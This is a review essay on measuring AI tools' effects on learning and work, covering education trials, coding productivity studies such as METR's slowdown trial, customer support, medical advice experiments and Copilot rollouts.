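Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019), in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, collected 141 randomised trials with more than 1.2 million pupils. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) in England and the National Center for Education Evaluation in the United States commissioned the trials. Both funders require independent evaluators and tests that don't follow the programme too closely, and both publish every result.

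The average effect across the 141 trials was 0.06. According to Loughborough University's *Uninformative trials and their causes*, this means a random pupil in the programme has a 51.7% chance of outscoring a random pupil in the control group. Hattie's synthesis of more than 800 education meta-analyses found an average of 0.40. The largest effect in any trial was 0.74, which is below the average of 0.867 that Wang and Fan reported for ChatGPT. The trials covered many kinds of programme and ended before today's chatbots existed, so they can't show that ChatGPT's effect is small, but they make an average of 0.867 hard to believe without equally careful studies.

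Lortie-Forgues and Inglis suggest that the earlier research behind the programmes may have been unreliable, that the programmes may have been badly designed or delivered, or that the trials may have been too small to detect real effects. Only unreliable earlier research would make the drop from 0.40 a correction. If delivery was poor, the drop would reflect a real difference, since a programme that works when its inventor runs it can fail when busy teachers do. Small samples don't explain a low average, because they make individual results less precise without pushing them towards zero. They help explain why 40% of the trials were uninformative, meaning that their results were about as consistent with an effective programme as with an ineffective one.

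In *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?*, Camilla Nevill, the EEF's head of evaluation, defends the trials but agrees that delivery is a problem and concedes that some early programmes needed more development before testing. The data modestly support this explanation, because the EEF's trials under favourable conditions found slightly larger effects than its trials under ordinary ones. Nevill also points out that the control group usually carries on with normal teaching, so a result of zero may mean that both approaches worked equally well.

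Small effects can also be worth having. Many researchers still call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.8 large, but Kraft (2020) notes that these thresholds come from a handful of tightly controlled laboratory experiments in the 1960s, mostly on undergraduates. He argues that researchers judging an effect's size should also consider the programme's cost and whether it can be scaled up. Between the ages of roughly 10 and 12, pupils' scores on one standardised reading test rise by only about 0.23 a year, from teaching and growing up combined. An effect of 0.06 is about a quarter of that, which would be a good return on a cheap chatbot but a poor one on an expensive programme. Such a small effect is also very hard to detect, and Nevill estimates that a trial would need more than 800 schools to pick up an effect of 0.05 reliably.

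### Performance with the tool and skill without it

In the 15 comparisons where students could use ChatGPT in the final test (some counted twice because the two meta-analyses overlap), a high score does not necessarily mean that students learned anything. In one of these studies, the AI group translated a text with ChatGPT while the control group translated it by hand. This is a reasonable test of how well people translate with ChatGPT, but a poor test of whether ChatGPT taught them to translate. Programming students' results also depend on whether the exam allows AI.

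*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) measured both outcomes in the same students, nearly a thousand of them in about 50 mathematics classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised on set problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Only the practice period differed between groups. The control group had textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat interface much like ChatGPT, and a third had GPT Tutor. Both tools ran on GPT-4, but GPT Tutor's instructions included the correct solutions and common mistakes, and told it to give hints without revealing the answer.

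An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the scores in detail. The table shows them on a scale of 0 to 100, adjusted for students' previous grades and other differences between classes.

| | Control arm | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with any AI available | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without AI | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

During practice, students using GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, which had no AI, and those using GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group, while those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same as it. GPT Tutor's effect fell from about 1.26 standard deviations in practice to almost zero in the exam.

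The test doesn't explain the missing gain, because each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem that all three groups had worked on, so any skill they had picked up should have been easy to detect. Students misjudged the result. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam.

Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a crutch. Students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and GPT Base answered correctly only 51% of the time. Its errors could have misled students, but exam results were not significantly worse on the kinds of problem where it tended to reason wrongly. Its arithmetic mistakes may have done a little harm. This evidence supports the crutch explanation but doesn't prove it, because the study didn't randomise how students used the tool.

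An experiment with four sessions and a 2023 model can't settle whether AI tutors help people learn. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) contrasts it with an experiment by Kestin and colleagues in undergraduate physics, where students learned more from a specially designed AI tutor than from active-learning classes. The paper also warns against treating the fact that GPT Tutor avoided harm as evidence that it improved learning, an easy mistake when the practice scores are so high.

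A productivity study usually needs to measure performance with the tool, because employees will continue to have it. For an employer, the 48% gain with the tool may matter more than the 17% drop without it. Unaided skill also matters if staff have to catch the AI's mistakes, or if the firm expects its juniors to become experts. Students who relied on GPT Base, for example, needed to know some mathematics to notice that about half its answers were wrong.

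A misuse study also needs to measure performance with the tool if the attacker would have the model throughout. If researchers took it away before the test, they could miss most of the danger. They would need to measure retained skill as well if an attacker might learn from the model and then lose access, for instance because the company closes the account. A written quiz is a poor test of whether people could carry out a practical procedure with the model's help, because those who can consult it during the quiz may simply copy its answers.

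### When a closely matched test is the right one

Independent tests can instead understate a tool's benefit. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tutor to teach trainee nurses how to calculate children's drug doses, and the share of correct calculations rises from 60% to 90%. Only 2 of the 100 questions in the general nursing exam involve such doses, so the average exam score rises by 0.6 marks. If exam scores have a standard deviation of 10 marks, the effect is 0.06 standard deviations, the same as the average in the large education trials. An evaluator who looked only at the exam scores would conclude that the tutor was nearly useless, although the trainees now make a quarter as many dosing errors.

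Gilbert and Soland describe such a test as "under-aligned" with the programme. The hospital needs a test of dose calculation, even if it has to write one itself. It should base the questions on real prescriptions rather than the tutor's exercises, because trainees might do well on questions that repeat the tutor's wording and still make mistakes on the ward. It should also give the control group equal practice with the test format.

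Some reviewers would reject the result anyway. According to a post in HuffPost, Evidence for ESSA, a website that assesses programmes for American schools, excludes tests made by researchers or developers, even reliable and valid ones, because they "enormously overstate effect sizes". The rule is sensible for a site that compares many programmes and can't investigate every test, but it would exclude the evidence most relevant to the hospital. Still, an outsider who sees only the published result can't tell whether the hospital chose a narrow test because the job required it or because the tutor did well on it, unless the hospital recorded its choice and reasons before the trial began.

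## Set tasks and real work: trials of AI tools on the job

AI improves programming students' exam results mainly when they can use it in the exam. In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) pooled ten studies and found an average effect of 0.76 standard deviations where the exam allowed AI and −0.06 where it did not. They also pooled 14 studies of programmers' productivity. Programmers usually keep their tools, so losing access matters less, but the benefit still varied by setting. The average effect was 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory studies, 0.19 in enterprises and 0.01 in open-source projects.

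### Fourteen studies in three settings

Across all 14 studies, the average effect on productivity was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58. Setting explained about 36% of the variation between studies. If setting made no difference, gaps this large between settings would arise by chance about once in 200. Maier and colleagues also tested other features, such as the programming language and the participants' experience, but none had a clear effect.

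The averages for real work are very uncertain, though. The enterprise average comes from only four estimates, and its p-value implies an interval from about −0.3 to 0.7. AI could therefore have reduced productivity in enterprises or raised it almost as much as in the laboratory. Given the variation across all the studies, the true effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 1.3.

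The three groups of studies also differ in more than their setting.

| | Laboratory | Enterprise | Open source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect estimates | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Average effect | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Estimates that measure time | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Estimates that count commits or lines of code | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Estimates with a higher risk of bias | 7 | 2 | 1 |

All the laboratory studies timed a task, while most field estimates count lines of code or commits, which are saved changes to a program. A count can rise without any extra work, for example if programmers save their changes in smaller pieces. But counts can also make a real benefit look small on a standardised scale, because programmers' weekly output varies so much. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), developers in Microsoft's control group averaged 9.4 commits a week before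 the experiment, with a standard deviation of 14.9. A tool that doubled their output would therefore have an effect of 0.63 standard deviations, less than the laboratory average of 0.73. At the consulting firm Accenture, a doubling would be 0.43. Part of the drop from 0.73 in the laboratory to 0.19 in the field is therefore probably due to the change in how output is measured.

Only two of the field estimates measure time. Paradis and colleagues' *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reported a 21% speedup at a company, but the researchers set the task, as Becker, Rush and colleagues note in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The other estimate comes from Becker and colleagues' own trial at METR, where AI slowed people down. It is the only one of the 16 estimates that times people on their own work.

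Some of the drop may also occur because laboratory studies overstated the benefit. The average effect was 0.50 in studies with a higher risk of bias and 0.08 in the rest, although that difference could be due to chance. Every laboratory study is in the higher-risk group, so the pooled data can't show whether weak methods or easier tasks produced the large effects. Two laboratory studies had an unusually strong influence on the overall average, and leaving out a single study could lower that average to as little as 0.24.

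Less precise studies tended to report larger effects, a pattern that selective publication would produce. Maier and colleagues suspect that it reflects real differences between settings instead, because trim-and-fill, a procedure that adds hypothetical studies to fill gaps in the funnel plot, added none. This is only weak evidence against selective publication, since trim-and-fill is unreliable when effects vary this much. Maier and colleagues didn't fit a selection model, the kind of adjustment that helped shrink the education average by two-thirds.

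Maier and colleagues also observe that the average stayed roughly constant as new studies appeared, and suggest that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. The data are a very weak test of this. Several studies from 2024 and 2025 used Copilot when it still ran on a version of GPT-3. All the field studies also date from those two years, so the shift towards real work could have hidden any improvement in the tools.

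### A small program written against the clock

One of the seven laboratory studies is an early trial of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 and randomly gave some of them Copilot. Everyone had to write the same toy web server in JavaScript. The control group could search the internet and use programming forums. Pay ranged from $20 to $160, depending on speed.

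Those who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a saving of 56%. The interval for the time saved is wide, from 21% to 89%, but even a 21% saving would be useful.

Counting only the programmers who finished could distort the result. If Copilot helped some slow programmers finish when they would otherwise have given up, their long times would raise only the Copilot average and make the tool look less helpful than it was. The completion rate was 7 percentage points higher with Copilot, which could be due to chance, so any distortion was probably small.

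The task limits how far the result applies to ordinary programming. A program counted as finished when it passed 12 automated tests, which participants could read in advance. Participants did not have to understand an old system, agree on a design with colleagues or write code that others could maintain. Becker and colleagues add that many similar servers probably appear in the model's training data. Peng and colleagues, most of whom worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, acknowledged that the benefit may vary across tasks and languages, and that they had not examined the quality of the code.

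Set tasks don't always produce gains this large. Cui and colleagues mention a laboratory study by Vaithilingam and colleagues that found no significant difference in programmers' completion times. They also describe an experiment in which AI raised consultants' productivity by 12% to 25% on 18 tasks that imitated their daily work.

### Copilot at three large firms

Cui and colleagues analysed field experiments that tested the same product between September 2022 and December 2023. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave Copilot to a randomly chosen group of developers before the rest. The trials covered 4,867 developers in total. The main outcome was the number of pull requests, which are packages of finished code that developers submit for colleagues to review.

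Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%. This is far below the 126% rise in output per hour implied by Peng and colleagues' figures. Copilot probably improved after their web server study, so a weaker tool is unlikely to explain the smaller gain. More likely explanations are chance or differences in the people, the work or the measure. Developers also spend part of the week on work other than writing code, which limits how much a coding assistant can raise weekly output.

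The 26% applies to developers who used the tool, and many never did. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered Copilot signed up. Reminder emails five months later raised sign-ups to 42.5%. To avoid a selection effect, Cui and colleagues compared everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not, then scaled up the difference to allow for low uptake.

The calculation is easiest to follow for the first 29 weeks at Microsoft. Developers with access completed 3.9% more pull requests than the control group. Uptake averaged about 18%, weighted by when people joined. If the offer affected only people who took it up, their gain must have been about 3.9/0.18, or 22%. Dividing by such a small share also raises the standard error, from 3.8 to 22 percentage points. The headline estimate is more precise because it adds later months and the third firm, and gives more weight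 to weeks when uptake differed most between the groups.

In an appendix, Cui and colleagues estimate the effect of being offered the tool (the intention-to-treat effect) at 4.7% for Microsoft and Accenture together, with an interval from about −2% to 12%. Uptake later rose to about three-quarters of Microsoft's original treatment group, so 4.7% would have been too low as a long-term forecast.

The results are less consistent than the pooled figure suggests. The estimated rise in pull requests was 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Commits rose by 14%, about half as much as pull requests, and that rise was not statistically significant. Accenture had also abandoned an earlier experiment after laying off 42% of the participants. The estimate from that experiment was −39%, which is too imprecise to show much by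 itself, but including it lowers the pooled gain to 21%. The companies ran the experiments for their own purposes and did not register them in advance.

It is also unclear whether 26% more pull requests means 26% more useful work. Cui and colleagues argue that the amount of work in a pull request is fairly stable within each firm. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests after developers adopted Copilot, which is evidence against a large increase in bad code. At Accenture, however, the share of builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) that succeeded fell by 17%.

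### Experienced developers on their own code

METR's trial avoided the counting problem by fixing each task before deciding whether the developer could use AI. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, paid them $150 an hour and asked them to list real bugs and features they planned to work on. The developers predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether to allow AI for that task. Because each developer did both kinds of task, differences in skill between developers mattered much less.

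The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, and took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. METR (2026) gives an interval from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is very uncertain, but the data are hard to reconcile with a substantial average saving in this group. The raw averages differed by 34%. Becker and colleagues adjusted this to 19% because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' earlier predictions.

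The three programming studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the benefit.

| | Peng and colleagues | Cui and colleagues | Becker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One toy web server | Whatever the job required | Developers' own bugs and features |
| Code | A short template | Firms' products and clients' systems | Mature projects averaging 1.1 million lines |
| People | Freelancers, with 6 years of coding on average | Employees, from junior to senior | Contributors with 5 years on the same project on average |
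| Quality check | 12 visible automated tests | The firm's usual review | Review to the project's standards |
| Main tool | Copilot, 2022 | Copilot, 2022–2023 | Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 |
| Result | 56% less time | 26% more pull requests among users | 19% more time |

The models in METR's trial were much newer than those in the other two, so weaker technology can't explain the worse result. Familiarity with the code is a more likely reason. Someone who has worked on a project for five years often knows where a bug is and how to fix it, which leaves less for an assistant to contribute. The slowdown was larger on the tasks developers knew best. The developers also said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects and performed worse in large, complicated ones.

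The projects' quality standards probably mattered too. In preliminary tests on some of the same projects, AI agents working alone often got the core function right but left out documentation and tests or broke the project's style rules. Such code might pass automated checks like those for the web server, but a maintainer would send it back. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. In screen recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and correcting AI output and 4% waiting for it.

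Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer for the other ten. With only 16 developers, they couldn't reliably separate the causes, and they warn against relying on any one of them.

In a blog post about the trial, the programmer Willison (2025) initially blamed the slowdown on the learning curve. More than half of the developers had never used Cursor, the code editor that most of them used for AI help, and the one person with over 50 hours of experience worked faster with AI. Nate Rush, who helped run the trial, replied that earlier studies had found speedups among people with no more experience with their tools. Developers who had used Cursor before also showed a similar slowdown, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. Inexperience is therefore a poor explanation for why this trial's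 results differed from earlier ones, although hundreds of hours of practice might still have helped.

### What the developers believed

The developers in METR's trial expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. If a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI and took 119 with it, a developer who thought AI had saved 20% would have believed the task needed about 149 minutes without it. Specialists' forecasts were no better. Economists predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

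The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, as their predictions for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). But they misjudged how AI affected their speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have led them to think it was also faster.

In the web server study, by contrast, participants underestimated the benefit. They guessed that Copilot made them 35% more productive, when the time saved was 56%. A fixed discount on people's own estimates would therefore make some surveys less accurate, including this one. Any discount below 100% would also have left the METR developers' estimate as a speedup, when they had actually slowed down.

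The tools have since changed greatly. During 2025, open-source developers increasingly adopted agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out longer jobs while the developer does something else. METR now thinks developers probably gain more from AI than they did in early 2025. Its follow-up trial could not reliably measure the gain, partly because keen users did not want to work without AI. The 19% slowdown is still useful evidence of how far results from set tasks can mislead, but it is a poor estimate of what programmers gain from AI today.

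### A sizeable gain in customer support

The benefit sometimes persists in real work. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company who answered technical questions from small businesses by text chat. The company introduced an assistant that suggested replies and relevant documents. Access to it raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15% on average.

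Apart from a small pilot, the company did not randomise access, and simply comparing agents with and without the assistant greatly overstates its benefit. Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour, while those who never received it resolved 1.7, a difference of 47%. But the first group was already resolving 2.0 an hour before getting it. They improved by 25%, and part of that could reflect growing experience or an easier time of year.

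Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore reached the 15% estimate by comparing each agent's change with that of agents without the assistant in the same month, adjusting for time in the job. The estimate is reliable if both groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. This is plausible because limited training places and the need to keep teams staffed largely determined who got access when. The fall from 47% to 15% is a correction to the estimate, because all three figures describe the same people doing the same job.

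Several features of the job suited the assistant. Agents dealt with similar problems all day, and the AI company had trained the system on the firm's own past chats, labelled by outcome and by whether a top performer had handled them. The system could therefore pass on the local knowledge that the developers in METR's study found missing from their tools. It made suggestions during the chat without needing a prompt, and made none when it had too little relevant data. Agents had three hours of training and could ignore any suggestion.

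The company also had many inexperienced agents, in an industry where about 60% of agents leave their jobs each year. Newer and less skilled agents resolved about 30% more problems per hour with the assistant, and agents with two months' experience who used it performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. The most experienced agents gained little, and the quality of the best agents' chats fell slightly. The average gain therefore depends on the experience and skill of a firm's staff. If a fifth of the staff were beginners who gained 30% and everyone else gained nothing, the average gain would be 6%.

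The measured outcome was also close to what the employer wanted. A resolved chat is finished work, whereas a block of code may still need review, correction and integration. Some of the improvement persisted when the software broke down, particularly among agents who had followed its advice closely, which suggests that they had learned from it.

No laboratory study tested this assistant, so nobody knows whether its benefit shrank in real use. A set task might have shown a gain of 30% or more with new recruits and almost none with veterans.

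### What each kind of experiment estimates

The economist John List has run field experiments since the early 1990s, but he thinks his profession has become too quick to dismiss the laboratory. In *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, List (2026) argues that the two kinds of experiment estimate different quantities, so one can't replace the other. He starts from the average effect on the people of interest in their normal environment, when they don't know that anyone is studying them. A laboratory experiment can differ from this in four ways:

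laboratory effect − reference effect = Δ(people) + Δ(environment) + Δ(awareness) + Δ(participation)

The first two terms cover convenient volunteers and artificial tasks. The third covers changes in behaviour when people know researchers are watching, and the fourth arises because people can decline to take part. A field experiment has none of the four if the people in it don't know about it.

METR's trial removed the first two differences by studying experienced developers on their own projects, but the other two, awareness of the experiment and who chose to participate, could remain. Some developers said they had used AI more than usual because of the experiment, and people who rely heavily on AI may have been less willing to join. Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that either effect caused the slowdown.

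List's formula covers only real differences between situations, not errors such as uneven dropout. On this view, the web server result may be accurate for freelancers writing a small program in 2022 but not apply to a team maintaining a million lines of code.

It is also easier to get a sound estimate in the laboratory. Peng and colleagues could give everyone the same task and score it automatically. Microsoft had to wait months for developers to try Copilot, and it ended the experiment early because developers in the control group wanted access too. A short experiment can therefore show the effect of using a tool more clearly, while a field trial also reflects whether people use it and how it fits into the rest of their work.

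The share of a gap attributed to each of the four terms can depend on the order in which they change, so adding them up can be misleading. Suppose AI saves beginners 50% of their time on a toy program and experts 30%. On a large, old codebase, it saves beginners 40% but makes experts take 20% longer. Moving from beginners on the toy program to experts on the old codebase lowers the saving by 70 percentage points. If the people change first, they account for 20 of those points and the codebase for 50. If the codebase changes first, it accounts for 10 and the people for 60. Researchers can't divide up the gap between the web server study and METR's trial without testing the combinations in between.

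List's formula doesn't address whether a field result applies in another place or time. Microsoft's experiment estimated the benefit of an early autocomplete tool for its own developers in 2022 and 2023. A bank choosing a coding agent today could rely on that estimate only if it had reason to think its staff, code and tool were similar enough, and a coding agent is clearly too different from an early autocomplete tool.

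## What the model can do and what its user gets from it

A language model may answer a question correctly when researchers type it in, yet give little help to someone who has the same problem but describes it badly. Elicitation means using prompting, tools and practice to get the best help a model can give. Researchers can spend weeks on it before they test a model, while an ordinary user may try one question and stop.

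Suppose a model working alone answers 90% of tax questions correctly. Accountants answer 60% correctly without it and 75% when they use it, an uplift of 15 percentage points. If their firm offers the model to all of them but only 40% use it, the average effect of offering it is 40% of 15, or 6 points. A reader who saw only the model's 90% score could expect a much larger gain.

Even when a model is tested without users, its score depends on how testers elicit its abilities. In the medical tests that Wu and colleagues ran (described below), a prompt asking for complete answers improved general-purpose models but made specialised clinical tools worse. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities could mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers elicited it poorly or that safeguards interfered. Readers can't tell which explanation applies unless the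 testers describe their elicitation.

### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) compared models alone with people using them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The 1,298 participants, all UK adults, chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered. An answer counted as identifying the problem if it included at least one condition from a list that four other doctors had compiled.

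The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
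| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses it after using the model | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The models identified the problem 95% of the time by themselves, but participants who used them were worse at naming conditions than the control arm, whose odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times as high. That ratio implies that somewhat under half of the control arm's answers succeeded. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action, which participants got right about 43% of the time.

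Some of the loss occurred because participants left out important details. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also responded inconsistently. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

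Participants lost more correct conditions when they chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they did little better than someone picking from the suggestions at random. Their shorter lists were also less likely to include a correct condition, which probably explains part of the drop between the second and third rows of the table.

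Doctors normally ask questions to turn a patient's vague worry into a description they can use, but a written scenario already gives the model that description. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between the worry and the usable description. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history agreed with the final one in 66 cases. A model that answers the first message without asking anything can miss much of this information.

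Exam questions don't test that skill. Bean and colleagues also gave the models licensing-exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while participants using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

The participants weren't ill, though, and the researchers paid them £2.25 each. Real patients might describe their symptoms more carefully, or panic and describe them worse. The scenarios covered common conditions, whose symptoms people may already recognise, and the models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but think it unclear whether their users would too.

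### Doctors with a newer model

An updated version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial from April 2026 that tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.4. 101 American generalist doctors each wrote plans for six cases of the kind that generalists send to specialists for advice. Each doctor handled two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available and two with any resource they liked. An automated grader compared the plans with specialists' ratings of possible actions, giving more weight to errors that could do more harm.

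The doctors scored higher when they could use AI. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, by contrast, access to a language model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, according to *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024). But even with AI, the doctors in the newer trial scored below leading models working alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Adding all of its recommendations to their plans would have raised their scores above GPT-5.4's, because the doctors and the model tended to miss different things.

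The scoring may exaggerate how far the doctors fell short. The grader often counted an action as missing unless the plan stated it explicitly. Many of the missing actions were follow-up or advice to patients, which a doctor might take for granted. Language models had also drafted the possible actions that the specialists rated, so the scoring may have favoured the sort of plan a model writes.

### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

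These medical results fit a pattern seen before chatbots became common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people using AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

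In one of those experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In the same experiment, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with an AI that was right 73% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Across all the experiments, combinations beat both the person and the AI where people were stronger (by 0.46), and fell short of the AI where it was stronger (by 0.54). Users can therefore score higher with a model than it scores alone, but weaker users may not get close to its score.

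Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a follow-up meta-analysis limited to generative AI, in which AI agents find the studies, extract the results and regularly update the estimates. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. It found the same pattern as the earlier experiments. People with AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35.

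The 0.35 comes from only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments also test the AI alone. Comparing the combination's score with the higher of the other two also makes the combination look slightly worse than it is, since one of those scores may be higher by luck. With 50 people or answers behind each score, this bias is at most about 0.08, too small to explain the shortfall. The 0.53 may be too high, because the analysis leaves out unpublished work and its lopsided funnel plot is a possible sign of publication bias. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 at each stage.

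Uplift is how much better people perform with AI than without it. For an employer who could let the AI do the job by itself, it matters more whether a person with AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

### When people don't use the tool

In most set-task studies, everyone in the AI group uses the tool, but at work many people ignore it. This lowers the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect across everyone offered the tool. If 40% of staff use a tool and gain 20%, that average is 8%.

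Microsoft's trials of its 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams, closely match this example. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms, each with a 50% chance of getting a licence. The control group spent 2.8 hours a week reading email, and workers with a licence spent 12 minutes less, a saving of 7%. Only about 40% of licence holders used Copilot in a typical week, and the estimated saving for users was 31 minutes, or 18%.

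The 7% figure requires few assumptions because it comes from comparing two randomly chosen groups. The 18% figure is that saving scaled up to account for low uptake, as Cui and colleagues did for programmers. It is valid only if having a licence had no effect on people who didn't use it. Comparing users with non-users would be worse because of selection effects. In the trial with GPT-5.4, the difference in scores between doctors who used AI and those who did not was larger than the difference between the randomised groups. Wu and colleagues call the comparison of users with non-users non-causal, since the doctors' skill or the difficulty of the case may have influenced who used the AI.

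The estimate for users also depends on who counts as a user. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analysed an expanded version of the experiment, with 7,137 workers at 66 firms. Workers offered Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, and the estimated saving for regular users, who used it in at least half the weeks, was 3.6 hours. The estimate for regular users assumes that occasional users saved nothing. But over 90% of workers with access tried Copilot at least once, and if all of them count as users, the saving per user is about 1.4 hours. If instead 36% of workers were regular users and 55% were occasional users who saved half an hour each, regular users would have saved about 2.8 hours a week.

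The average saving rose from 12 minutes in the first analysis to 1.3 hours in the second, mostly because the researchers changed how they measured email time. The first measure counted time spent reading messages. The second counted whole sessions in Outlook, including gaps of up to 15 minutes between emails, so workers could lower their total by handling email in fewer blocks.

Both estimates for users come from people who chose to use Copilot. Workers who didn't use it may have had less to gain from it, so a firm that required everyone to use it might get a smaller saving.

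British government departments have also tried Copilot, but measured the benefit by asking staff. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026) ran a six-month trial with 3,549 staff. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reported that they saved an average of 19 minutes a day, or about 95 minutes in a five-day week. The department had not allocated licences at random, so its analysts adjusted for differences between users and a comparison group, but they could adjust only for differences they had measured. Only 1,716 users answered the survey, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

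The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), allocated 3,000 licences at random and estimated a saving of about 60 minutes a week. According to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, this figure allows for uneven use and for bias in who answered the survey. HMRC's better design may explain why its estimate is lower, but the two departments also do different work. Both figures rely on people's own estimates of the time they saved, and such estimates were badly wrong among the programmers in METR's trial.

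### Practice, training and agents

Workers with access to Copilot used it in an average of 6% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. If workers at both firms gained 20% in the weeks they used it, offering access would produce an average gain of about 1% at the first firm and 15% at the second. The firm people worked for explained about 26% of the variation in use, compared with 12% for their previous work habits. Training or management could be responsible for the differences between firms, but Dillon and colleagues had no data on either.

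Training can increase the benefit just by persuading more people to start using the tool. In HMRC's trial, 46% of non-users cited worries about security and privacy, and the evaluation found that staff in particular roles needed more practical training. HMRC now requires staff to complete a 90-minute session before they get a licence, according to Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI*. That requirement could raise the average benefit per licence even if the session taught nothing, because people with little interest in Copilot might not attend. To measure the effect of the training itself, HMRC would have to randomise who receives it.

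Successful training can also make the benefit per user look smaller. Suppose training raises use from 40% to 60% of staff, and the new users gain 10% while the original users still gain 20%. The average gain across all staff rises from 8% to 10%, but the average among users falls from 20% to about 17%.

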